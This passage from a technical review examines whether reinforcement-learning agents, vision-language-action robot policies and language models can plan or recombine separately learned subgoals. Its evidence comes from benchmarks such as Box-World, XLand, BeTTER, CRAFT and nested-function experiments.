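Here the agent can open only one box with each of the blue, orange and green keys. The box with the purple lock also contains a green key, but the agent never gets a purple key, so it can ignore that box. The rule "open whatever lock fits the key you hold" therefore always leads to the gem. Each key is the cue for the next step, as in automatic chaining.

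With forward branching, an agent following the same rule has to guess whenever two locks fit its key. If a level has four wrong branches, each starting from a different key, the rule succeeds one time in sixteen. A score of 98% with forward branching thus shows that the agent considers what lies beyond the next box, while the same score with backward branching doesn't.

### What the control agent's failure shows

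The relational agent and the control agent learned by the same trial-and-error method, and neither had an added planner. They differed in how easily they could relate objects in different parts of the room. The control agent may have failed because it couldn't reliably tell which key opened which distant lock, which any search would need to know. The difference in their results therefore doesn't establish that only the relational agent plans.

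The relational agent did represent this relation. In one part of its attention module, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. This was still true when Zambaldi and colleagues changed the input so that a key and its lock no longer looked alike. The attention pattern shows which boxes the agent could open with a given key, but not whether the network worked out where each option would eventually lead.

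The control agent's sharp drop in performance on long chains is also weak evidence about recombination, because the agent had not mastered the training levels. If the four lengths were equally common, an agent that solved every level with up to three boxes and none with four would score 75% in training, but nobody would expect that agent to solve levels with six.

Networks can also learn the task without attention. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on chains of up to four boxes with wrong branches of three boxes, and several became nearly perfect. After 200 million steps, the best purely convolutional network solved about 50% of levels, a recurrent network better known for playing Sokoban solved about 80%, and the relational agent solved under 10%. The original control agent therefore probably struggled with the training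 levels because of its particular design or training. These results don't show whether the other networks could handle chains of ten boxes.

In *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020) turned Box-World into a test with no actions. Networks classified images as showing a complete path to the gem, a broken path or a single square. After training on paths of length one and two, none of the five networks did well on longer ones. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were about 0.6 for length three and slightly lower for length five. The most successful network labelled most of the broken paths as complete.

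Poor navigation or exploration can't explain these failures, since the networks only had to classify images. The networks may have failed to match keys to locks, or to follow the matches from one box to the next. A search would also have to follow these matches, so the experiment rules out execution problems but doesn't show whether the networks failed at search or at representation. Training on only two lengths, instead of the four that Zambaldi and colleagues used, may also have made the general rule harder to learn.

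### A gem with two locks

In *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019) built their own relational agent, which solved over 93% of ordinary Box-World levels with one to five boxes. They then made a harder version of Box-World in which the gem has two locks. The agent starts with two loose keys, and each begins a separate path to one of the keys it needs for the gem.

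Half of these levels contain an extra box called a bridge, which uses up a key from one path and gives the agent a key from the other. In ordinary Box-World, the agent can reject a box because its branch is a dead end. The key inside a bridge does lead towards the gem, but taking it leaves the agent unable to get both of the final keys. To see this by reasoning, the agent has to consider the two paths together.

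In two training runs, a relational agent with four rounds of attention never solved more than about 85% of levels. An agent cannot lose a level that has no bridge, so this agent solved at most about 70% of the levels that had one. Agents with a new form of attention that relates three objects at once did clearly better.

Even this puzzle has a shortcut. At the start, the bridge is the only box whose two colours both appear three times on the board, so an agent could find it by counting colours. Counting becomes unreliable once the agent has picked up some of the keys, because it has no memory of the original board. Clift and colleagues examined their best agent's attention but could not match it to a logically correct strategy, and they left open whether the agent was reasoning about the puzzle.

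### Choosing an order from a graph

In Box-World, the agent has to work out from the picture which steps depend on which. Sohn and colleagues, whose agent had to get fuel before lighting a furnace, gave it this information in a subtask graph. Preconditions in the graph can combine other subtasks with "and", "or" and "not", and a "not" means that completing one subtask can make another impossible. The agent already has a skill for every subtask, so it only has to decide which one to do next. At each step it also receives lists of the subtasks it has completed and those it can do now, along with the time remaining.

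Always taking the largest reward available works badly, because many valuable subtasks need preparation that earns nothing. Sohn and colleagues therefore devised a formula that gives each subtask i a score:

score(i) = ½r(i) + ½ Σ r(j) × ∂e(j)/∂x(i)

Here r is a subtask's reward, x(i) indicates whether the agent has completed subtask i, and e(j) is a smoothed measure of how close subtask j is to being available. The sum runs over all subtasks j, so a subtask scores highly if it brings other valuable subtasks closer to being available. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 points for making a stone pickaxe, but the pickaxe contributes to five other subtasks worth 1 point each, and the derivative is 0.5 for all five. The pickaxe then scores ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 2.5 = 1.15. A subtask that is worth 1 point and contributes to no others scores 0.5.

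A neural network first learned to imitate this formula and then improved through reinforcement learning. One part passes information up and down the graph, so that the reward for a late subtask can affect the scores of earlier ones. Another part uses the map to estimate how long each subtask will take.

The table gives results for graphs with randomly generated preconditions. A score of 0 matches an agent that picks available subtasks at random, and a score of 1 matches the best order found by exhaustive search. The first row uses new graphs the same size as the training graphs, and the other rows use larger graphs.

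| Layers in the graph | Subtasks | Trained network | Formula alone | Largest available reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.715 | 0.623 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.527 | 0.424 | 0.228 |

These graphs are a stronger test of new orders than those in Sohn and colleagues' second environment, which is based on Minecraft crafting recipes. All 640 graphs in that environment came from one hand-written set of recipes, with 200 used for training and 440 for testing. A network could learn during training that a stone pickaxe is worth making early and apply this to many test graphs. When the preconditions are random, the network has to use the graph it receives.

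Sohn and colleagues also compared the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning algorithm that simulates many possible continuations before choosing a step. It needed about 32,000 simulations to match the network on random graphs with 15 subtasks, and about 11,000 on the Minecraft-style graphs. Search guided by the network scored about 0.97 on the random graphs with 33,000 simulations, while exhaustive search needed about 648 million to find the best order.

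The network used the consequences of each subtask to choose the next one, without comparing complete sequences. This places it somewhere between a cached policy and search. It wasn't replaying a stored order, because it calculated its scores from a graph it had never seen. It also never performed a search of tens of thousands of steps, though an observer who saw only its results might think it had. The decline on deeper graphs shows the limits of this method, since an exhaustive search would take longer but still find the best order.

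### Websites built from familiar parts

A program can also generate the dependencies between subtasks during training. In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), one network builds tasks for other networks to learn from. It gets a larger reward for adding components when the best learner succeeds and is penalized for adding them when all the learners fail, so the tasks become harder as the learners improve.

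Most of the experiments involved simulated websites made from 40 components, such as text boxes, menus and navigation bars. The agent received information and had to enter each item in the right field, sometimes over several pages. It then faced five types of site that it had never seen in full, including flight booking and shopping. It succeeded on 92% to 98% of these tasks, while no competing method exceeded 23% on any of them.

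The test sites used the same 40 components as training, so this is good evidence that the agent could recombine familiar parts, but much weaker evidence that it could work out an order. The agent had to complete every relevant field before submitting a page, and submitting brought up the next page, so the rule "enter everything on the list, then submit" works on every site. The hard part is matching the information to the fields, especially on the shopping site, where a page had 183 elements.

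Gur and colleagues also generated gridworld levels with subtasks such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and dropping a ball in a box. Their agent solved 45% of the test levels, compared with 16% for an earlier method. Order matters more in these levels, but a locked door always needs a key, so an agent can learn each dependency as a routine, as in BabyAI.

Agents had more trouble with unfamiliar components. Gur and colleagues trained another agent on 3,500 components taken from 200 real websites and tested it on real sites kept out of training. It succeeded on 62% of the easiest login tasks and 44% of the hardest, but on only 23% of the easiest payment tasks and 9% of the hardest. On pages made from the original 40 components, its success rate ranged from 90% on address forms to 0% on a task that only required entering some text. An agent may not know how to use a component it wasn't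 trained on, so these failures are weak evidence about its ability to plan.

### Worlds with changing rules

An agent can't rely on a fixed list of dependencies if the rules of the world change from task to task. DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world, to generate a huge variety of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the original version, in which each task combined a game, a physical world and sometimes other players. A later version added production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. If the goal requires an object that doesn't exist yet, the agent has to make it, perhaps from other objects that it must make first.

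*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, trained an agent called AdA on tasks from this world. AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier trials. Its network's parameters stay fixed during the test. Some tasks show AdA all the production rules, and others hide some or all of them.

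Hidden rules make the results harder to interpret as evidence of planning. Even a perfect planner that hasn't seen the rules can't know on its first trial which objects to combine. It has to experiment, and can then repeat what works. In the task *Wrong Pair Disappears*, AdA began by trying different combinations, which led to either the solution or a dead end. On later trials it collected the right objects more efficiently. After eight trials it did almost as well as a version of the agent with extra training on the test tasks. This shows that AdA learns quickly from experience, but it could have improved by remembering a successful sequence instead of working one out.

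The first trial of a task with visible rules is a cleaner test, because the agent has the information it needs and no earlier solution to copy. In one such task, *Small Workstation, All Rules Visible*, AdA succeeded and human players failed. The DeepMind team thinks the humans probably failed because the task was hard to control, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was better at finding the order.

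The main test set had 1,000 tasks from the same random generator as the training tasks, each with a new exact combination of rules, goals and terrain. AdA improved with more trials on more than 80% of these tasks. But it had trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, which probably included many with similar chains of rules. This variety mattered, since agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse on the test, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks.

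The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand to cover different kinds of challenge. AdA and the human players improved at a similar pace over repeated trials. But AdA failed a few tasks that humans could solve, such as *Spacer Tool*, where the player must use one object to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA may have lacked the skill of using a tool, not just the ability to fit that skill into a plan.

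### A gridworld with hidden rules

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) brought production rules to a freely available gridworld that runs millions of steps per second. In its example task, the agent must place a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid contains no red circle. The agent first has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the two into a red circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes unsolvable until the next trial.

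Each task is a tree with the goal at its root. The program picks a goal, then adds rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on. Only the objects at the ends of the branches appear on the grid at the start. Distractor rules use up objects from the tree without producing anything useful. Every object exists only once, so an agent that triggers rules indiscriminately can make the goal unreachable. Tasks can have up to 18 rules.

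This resembles Box-World with forward branching, except that the dependencies differ in each task and the agent can't see them. Nikulin and colleagues also hid the goal in their experiments, so the agent had to infer it from its rewards. Their baseline agent, a recurrent network with 25 trials per task, performed far below the optimum, and on the most varied set of tasks this was still true after a trillion training steps.

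One test of generalization removed some types of goal from training but kept all the types of rule. The agent performed much worse on the missing goals, even in the simplest set of tasks. These tasks have trees of depth zero, which means the agent doesn't need to trigger any rules to produce the objects for its goal. An inability to chain rules therefore can't explain the poor results there. More likely, the agent struggled to discover a kind of goal it had never pursued. A test of ordering would instead keep the types of goal familiar and hold out particular chains of rules.

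### Tests from 2025

Researchers still use Box-World to compare network designs. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) puts two wrong paths in every training level. Other recent work uses gridworld tasks with longer chains of doors and keys. In one *ARM-FM* (2025) task, the agent must find a key, open a door, find a second key in the next room and open another door. A simpler task, with one key and one door, has procedurally generated versions, but only the map changes, so the order of steps stays the same.

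*ARM-FM* also uses a foundation model, such as a large language model, to write a "reward machine", which divides a task into stages and rewards the agent for completing each one. An agent trained this way doesn't have to discover the order, because the foundation model has supplied it.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates tasks and levels together, and its test problems include an underspecified version of a BabyAI level called *UnlockToUnlock*. In the original level, the agent must open one locked door to get what it needs to open another. If the task description leaves out some of these steps, the agent has to work them out. Such a level can test whether an agent finds an unstated order, as long as it never had to open one locked door to open another in training.

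## Why do robot policies fail when familiar subgoals are rearranged?

Most of the robots in this section run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further (fine-tune it) on recordings of people steering the robot through a few tasks. The robot may succeed on those tasks more than 90% of the time, but when researchers rearrange the subgoals, success can fall almost to zero, even if the instruction states what to do and in what order. Since the robot doesn't need to search for a plan when the order is given, its failure needs another explanation. Studies from 2026 point to three explanations: the robot sticks to a habitual first step, it infers its task from the scene instead of the instruction,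 or it finishes one skill in a position from which it can't start the next.

### A habit of starting with the burger

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduced BeTTER, a simulated benchmark with 10 basic tasks and 60 variations on them. It tested three VLAs: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6, and Being-H0.5. In one task, the robot packs a fast-food order. The training demonstrations showed it packing a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test, it had to pack fries and then a drink.

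| Policy | Burger, then fries (trained) | Burger, then drink (trained) | Fries, then drink (new) | Minimum expected for the new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% | 27% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% | 26% |

The last column gives a baseline for the new order, the product of the scores on the two trained orders. If a policy packs the burger with probability a, the fries with probability b and the drink with probability c, regardless of what it has already packed, it should score ab and ac on the trained orders and bc on the new one. The baseline is then a²bc, and because a is at most 1, the score on the new order should be at least that high. All three policies scored lower. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts each, so the result for GR00T-N1.6 could be due to chance. The other two policies scored too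 low for chance to be a likely explanation.

The policies tended to reach for the burger, which the instruction didn't mention. In training, every episode had begun with a full tray and a hand moving towards the burger, so a policy could choose its first movement correctly without using the instruction. The BeTTER team calls this behavioural inertia, and it resembles the slips of action that psychologists attribute to habit. The new order also made the scene unfamiliar, because in training the burger was always gone by the time the robot reached for the fries. The unfamiliar scene might have caused some failures by itself, but it wouldn't explain why the policies reached for the burger.

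A policy might also fail because it can't make the required movement. BeTTER tried to exclude this through "kinematic isolation", which means using only objects and positions that had appeared in training, so that the policy had already learned every movement. The precaution was necessary because a real robot arm running π0.5 often grasped at an object's old position after someone had moved it.

Robot policies can fail even when the movements are familiar. In a coffee-making task, the robot had to grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identified by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction gave the position, but only 5% of the time when it gave the colour. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the colour word clearly affected the policy's choice. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward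 movement, and the policy still moved down when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 had a different bias and usually took the upper object. It succeeded 100% of the time on "top" and 95% on "red" when the red object was at the top, but only 30% on "bottom" and 45% on "blue".

In another version of the fast-food task, a change in the number of burgers made the policies skip a step. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one of them before the fries, so a single remaining burger reliably meant that the fries came next. When a test episode began with only one burger, the policies went straight to the fries, though the paper doesn't report how often. Similarly, one of Epstein and colleagues' control pigeons pushed the box under the banana by chance and then climbed up. In both cases, the scene matched the middle of a familiar sequence and triggered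 the rest of it.

The real arm had similar trouble after learning to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. If the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then grasped at empty air. If the lemon was already in the basket, the arm often froze, although it only had to pack the mangosteen. BeTTER suggests that it froze because the image matched the middle of the task while the arm's resting position matched the beginning. However, the arm also started from rest when there was no lemon, and then it went directly to the mangosteen and packed it. It could therefore skip the first step in at least some scenes.

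The team attributes these failures to the compromises made in turning a large model into a fast robot controller. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with its 2-billion-parameter version lowered the score on questions about planning everyday activities from 40.8% to 33.4%. After further training, reducing the image resolution cut the score for locating objects from 29.5% to 7.5% but left the planning score unchanged. These tests didn't involve a robot, so they are only indirect evidence about the burger task. The demonstrations alone may explain the habit, since even a large network with sharp images would not have needed the instruction to choose its first movement.

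### Inferring the task from the scene

Standard benchmarks can easily miss such problems. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a model without robot pretraining scored 97.4% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Pretrained models scored about the same.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tested four VLAs already fine-tuned on LIBERO. They took six training tasks in which the robot moves an object to a target, all in the same scene, and made five new pairs of object and target. For instance, the training tasks included putting the wine bottle on the rack and the bowl on the stove, and a new task was to put the wine bottle on the stove.

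| Policy | Six trained pairs | Five new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |

Success rates varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. π0.5 put the wine bottle on the stove in 77% of attempts but the cream cheese on the stove in only 22%. π0-FAST succeeded in 88% of attempts at putting the cream cheese on the plate, but in no more than 8% on any other new pair. A test with only one new combination could therefore be very misleading. A newer model isn't necessarily better at new combinations, since GR00T N1.7 is the successor to the version in the BeTTER tests.

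Many of the failed attempts ended with the robot completing a familiar task. In one, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack. Overall, π0.5 completed a trained task with the right object but the wrong target in 38% of its attempts. π0 more often made the opposite mistake, completing a trained task with the right target but the wrong object in 49% of its attempts. When Yang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, it turned on the stove in one attempt and put the bowl on the plate in another.

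Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to a vision shortcut, in which the policy uses the image instead of the instruction. Their benchmark, Pick-Place, shows how training could encourage this. The scene always contains four cubes and four plates in matching colours, and the demonstrations only put each cube on the plate of its own colour. The policy needs the instruction to choose a cube, but once it is holding the blue cube, it can predict from the image alone that the blue plate comes next. Training therefore gives it no reason to use the rest of the instruction.

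After ordinary fine-tuning on these demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time on the four matching pairs and 8.4% on the other twelve. A real robot made the same kind of mistake when told to put the blue cube on the green plate. It picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate, so it followed the first half of its instruction, unlike the policies that always reached for the burger.

Ignoring the second half of the instruction doesn't fully explain the failures, because the policies still did poorly when they received one command at a time. Yang and colleagues trained them on separate picking and placing segments and then gave them the two commands in sequence. Success on the new pairs rose only to 25.7% for π0.5 and about 13% for two other policies. This is probably because the robot had practised placing things on the green plate only while holding the green cube, so carrying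 out the same command with another object was unfamiliar.

### Training on changed instructions

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called CRAFT, which pairs recorded images with new instructions. For example, it might take an image from a recording of the robot carrying the blue cube to the blue plate, and change the instruction to name the green plate. No demonstration contains the right movement for this combination of image and instruction. Another recording shows the robot putting the green cube on the green plate, but copying its movement directly would be wrong because the arm was in a different position.

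CRAFT gets around this by having the network produce two internal summaries. The state summary comes from the image alone and describes the situation. The skill summary comes from the image and the instruction together, and should indicate only which skill the robot needs now. The network f chooses a movement from the two. CRAFT takes the skill summary from the changed pair and the state summary from the recording with the green cube, then trains the network so that

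f(state: green-cube recording; skill: blue-cube image with the "green plate" instruction) ≈ movement in the green-cube recording

The skill summary can support the right movement only if it specifies "place on the green plate", even though the image it came from shows a blue cube. The network therefore has to get the target from the instruction.

A changed instruction can also leave the current skill the same. While the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, it makes no difference which plate comes later, so CRAFT trains the network to keep its original movement. Both kinds of change were necessary. Training π0.5 with only the changes that affect the current skill gave 14.7% on the new pairs, training with only the changes that don't gave 0.4%, and training with both gave 84.2%.

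The table shows success on new combinations in Pick-Place and in a harder version where the robot must also press a button of a given colour. The demonstrations for the harder version covered only two of the eight combinations, all red and all blue.

| Policy | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | One command at a time | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Pick, place | 8.4% | 25.7% | 84.2% |
| π0 | Pick, place | 2.8% | 12.7% | 64.3% |
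| GR00T N1.7 | Pick, place | 1.1% | 13.1% | 72.1% |
| π0.5 | Pick, place, press | 0.7% | 5.8% | 62.6% |
| π0 | Pick, place, press | 0.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Pick, place, press | 1.1% | 2.0% | 31.9% |

On a real robot, CRAFT raised success on new pairs from 9 out of 60 attempts to 43 out of 60, while success on the demonstrated pairs stayed at 19 out of 20. CRAFT adds no new demonstrations, so missing data about how to grasp or place can't have caused most of the original failures.

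These tests of recombination are weaker than they appear. CRAFT builds its changed instructions from exactly the combinations that the demonstrations left out, which are also the test combinations. The policy is therefore trained on every test instruction, though never with a demonstration of the whole task. This resembles the data augmentation that Ghugare and colleagues proposed for stitching, which also joins pieces during training. A stricter test would keep some combinations out of the changed instructions as well. Yang and colleagues also used the test combinations to choose which saved version of each network to report, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

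CRAFT changes only which familiar steps are paired. The robot always picks, then places, then presses, and Yang and colleagues say tasks whose order varies are outside the method's scope. It is therefore unclear whether the same training would correct a habit such as starting with the burger.

### When one skill ends where the next can't begin

A policy that follows every instruction correctly can still fail at the handoff between skills. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, using BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household activities. They trained versions of π0.5 on separate skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. A controlling program calls the skills in turn. After every 200 simulation steps, a vision-language model inspects the camera images, and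 the program continues, retries or changes the plan.

Rui and colleagues tested the same skills in isolation and in a chain. For the isolated tests, they restored the simulator to its state at the start of a human demonstration of that skill. In the chain, each skill started from wherever the previous one had left the robot.

| Skill in isolation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
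| Pick up an object | 28 of 29 |
| Put an object in something | 11 of 13 |
| Put an object on something | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

When subgoals were chained together, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan across 30 attempts, three at each of ten tasks. Results by task ranged from 50% for turning on a radio to 0% for hiding Easter eggs. In one round of ten attempts, the robot fully completed one task.

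Long chains would lower the score even with perfect handoffs, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Across the isolated tests, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, or 87%. If every step succeeded at that rate and each attempt ended at its first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of the steps in plans of these lengths. It completed less than half that share, even though the controlling program could retry failed steps.

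This comparison is rough. Several skills had fewer than ten isolated attempts, and the chains used the skills in different proportions. A vision-language model scored the isolated skills and people reviewed its decisions, while one person scored the chains from video and gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference.

Rui and colleagues argue that a skill can achieve its own subgoal and still leave the robot badly placed for the next one. Moving to a can may count as achieved once the can is in view, even if the robot is still too far away to grasp it. The robot may also lose sight of the next object while opening a door. A person recording a demonstration avoids these situations, because someone about to pick up a can naturally stops within reach of it. The picking skill then learns only from these convenient starting positions.

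The racing car that comes out of a bend facing a wall has the same problem. Rui and colleagues propose that the controlling program should move on only if

φ ∧ ρ

where φ means that the current skill has achieved its subgoal and ρ means that the robot is ready for the next one. Before picking up a can, for example, ρ would require the can to be within reach, and before opening a door it would require the handle to be within reach.

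They tested a simple version by requiring the robot to be within arm's reach of its target after each movement. The robot then tried to move to a target 99 times, compared with 74 under the old rule, and completed one of the ten tasks instead of none. It solved the radio task because the stricter rule made it move closer before pressing the switch. One extra success in ten tasks is weak evidence that the rule helps in general.

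It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to handoffs. Of the 130 failed skill attempts in that round, 35 ended with the robot too far from its target, and in 37 it couldn't find the right object. In the other 58, it reached the object but failed to grasp, place or operate it. An awkward starting position may have contributed to many of these, but the counts can't show that. Resetting the scene to a familiar starting position before each skill would test the explanation directly, but the setup didn't allow it.

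### Making each skill cope with more starting positions

Training can prepare skills for awkward transitions. *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides demonstrations into overlapping skills, so each skill also trains on the end of the previous skill and the beginning of the next. It also trains several versions of each skill based on different assumptions. One version of a grasp, for example, might depend only on where the gripper is relative to the object, so it still works when the object moves. An AI agent reads descriptions of where each version should work and chooses which to use.

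The system solved 8 of 16 new combinations. One required the robot to put a blue block in a drawer and leave a red block inside, although in the demonstrations it had always removed the red block first. Success fell when Jiang and colleagues hid the descriptions from the agent but left the skills unchanged, so at least part of the success depended on knowing where each skill would work.

*RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's weakest skills extra training. Each type of skill, such as picking or pressing, has its own expert, a small set of parameters added to a shared vision-language-action model (VLA). A router selects the next unfinished subtask, and another network determines when the robot has completed it. The system runs the experts inside a world model, a network that generates video of their actions' predicted results, and records the first subtask they fail to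 finish in time. People then demonstrate the subtasks that cause the most failures, and only the matching experts train on the new recordings. With 150 extra demonstrations per robot, success on the original tasks rose from 13.3% to 75.0% on a single-arm robot and from 40.0% to 83.8% on a two-armed one.

Liu and colleagues then tested four sequences held out of training, with 20 attempts at each. The baseline was a VLA without separate experts, trained on the same number of extra demonstrations, spread evenly over the tasks. The expected rates in the table are calculated from each system's final success rate on the original tasks. For the two combined sequences, the calculation treats the halves as succeeding or failing independently.

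| New sequence | *RoboCoach*, expected | *RoboCoach*, actual | Baseline, expected | Baseline, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table, then make tea | 90% | 65% | 17% | 0% |
| Press the green button, then pull the lamp cord | 60% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Put away two shoes in reverse order, then close the box | 60% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Press two buttons in reverse order | 70% | 35% | 20% | 0% |

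*RoboCoach* succeeded in 28 of the 80 attempts, half of the 56 expected, so rearranging the steps was still a serious problem even though the router chose each subtask for the robot. In the button task, the same expert pressed both buttons, and reversing their order reduced success from 70% to 35%.

The baseline's skills were much weaker to begin with, and it would have been expected to succeed in only about 14 of 80 attempts, so its complete failure is less informative than it would otherwise be. Both systems used the same router and progress judge, so receiving subtasks one at a time can't by itself explain *RoboCoach*'s better results. Its advantage must have come from the targeted demonstrations, the separate experts or both. In simulation, training separate experts instead of a single shared set of parameters on the same targeted demonstrations raised success on familiar tasks by 3.4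 percentage points in one set of tasks and 13.2 in another.

### Leaving the order to a planner

A robot can also get its sequence of skills from an ordinary planning program. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) describes a robot that must bring a book from a table to a sofa. The planner has a description of each action's requirements and effects. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach, and afterwards the robot is holding the book and the book is no longer on the table. The planner searches for a sequence in which each action's requirements are met before the action starts. If the robot must also bring a vase, the planner can use the same descriptions to find a longer sequence, so nobody needs to demonstrate the combination.

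A planner needs to know what each skill has changed, but learned skills normally output only movements. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains each skill to output both the next movements and the probability that statements such as "the door is open" will be true after them. The planner uses these statements to decide when a skill has finished and what should come next.

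In one simulated task, the robot must press a button to open a barrier before it can push blocks to their goals on the other side. In a trial run, the experimenters gave the planner the goal of moving only one block into place, then closed the barrier while the robot was pushing it. The skill's predictions changed accordingly, and the planner had the robot reopen the barrier and finish pushing the block. Quartey and colleagues also used the method on a real robot whose demonstrations had always packed four coloured cubes. The method let the robot pack just some of them, such as the red and yellow ones.

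Quartey and colleagues present these as example runs and give no success rate for new combinations. The goals leave out parts of a familiar task, which is probably easier than reversing its order or pairing skills that never occurred together. The predictions were fairly reliable, at least in the barrier task. When one network learned the complete task, the statements it predicted were about 94% accurate in the best setup, compared with 79% for a separate network that only predicted statements.

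Of the systems in this section, this one comes closest to using search to pass a test that doesn't state the order of the subgoals, because it receives a goal and compares ways to reach it. But a standard planner does the search, using rules that people wrote for the task. In the red-door level, someone would have to add a rule that a chest can contain a key. The learned skills only move the robot and return the results. If the robot fails, though, researchers can read the planner's sequence and check whether it would have worked.

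## Do language models combine skills they learned separately?

Researchers can list every demonstration used to fine-tune a robot policy, but they can't list everything in a language model's training data, which usually includes a large share of the public internet. A model that combines two skills correctly may therefore have trained on that combination many times. This problem affected *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025), which tests whether models can read a question in an image and then answer it. The Molmo models handled the combination better than most, but one of their training datasets contained maths problems presented as images. The study excluded closed models because outsiders can't tell which skills those models trained on.

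Researchers often address this problem by teaching a model made-up functions or facts one at a time and then testing it on combinations, so they know which combinations it has been trained on. But a language model's training data also includes many nested formulas and multi-step questions, so it may already have learned a good deal about combining things in general.

### Nested functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another function adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. If we call these f and g, the model has to work out f(g("hess")) by applying g first, which gives "hesssseh", and then f, which removes the repeats to give "heseh". In the opposite order, f gives "hes" and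 g turns it into "hesseh".

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. In the first stage, the researchers showed it the code for single functions, collected its correct worked answers, and trained it on those answers with the code removed, so that it had to learn what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the problems gave only the names. The researchers trained some copies on single functions and others on pairs. They used either reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for each correct final answer, or rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce its own correct answers. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

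| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If solving a pair required only applying each function correctly, it should have solved about 81% of pairs, so its low score must have had another cause. Yuan and colleagues had a second language model classify the mistakes on problems with three functions. Without RL on pairs, the tested model dealt with only part of the problem in more than half of its answers, and misread how the functions were nested in more than a third. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

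RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions, to about 15%, but this is still below the calibrated baseline. A score of 64% on pairs implies 80% accuracy on each function, which predicts 51% for three functions and 41% for four. One likely reason for the gap is that the strings grow. The first stage used strings of three to ten letters, but a function that mirrors or repeats its input can produce a much longer string for the next function to process. The robot skills had a similar problem when they started from unfamiliar positions.

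The first stage may also have made the model worse at combining functions. Every problem in that stage contained a single function, so the model could have learned to explain one function and stop. RL on pairs might then have partly undone this habit instead of teaching something entirely new. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help distinguish these possibilities.

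In any case, f(g(x)) specifies which function to apply first, so this is a stated-order test and doesn't require a search for a plan.

### Training on parts and training on combinations

Other studies have found that training on separate skills is often not enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on individual maths skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training never rewarded combining skills.

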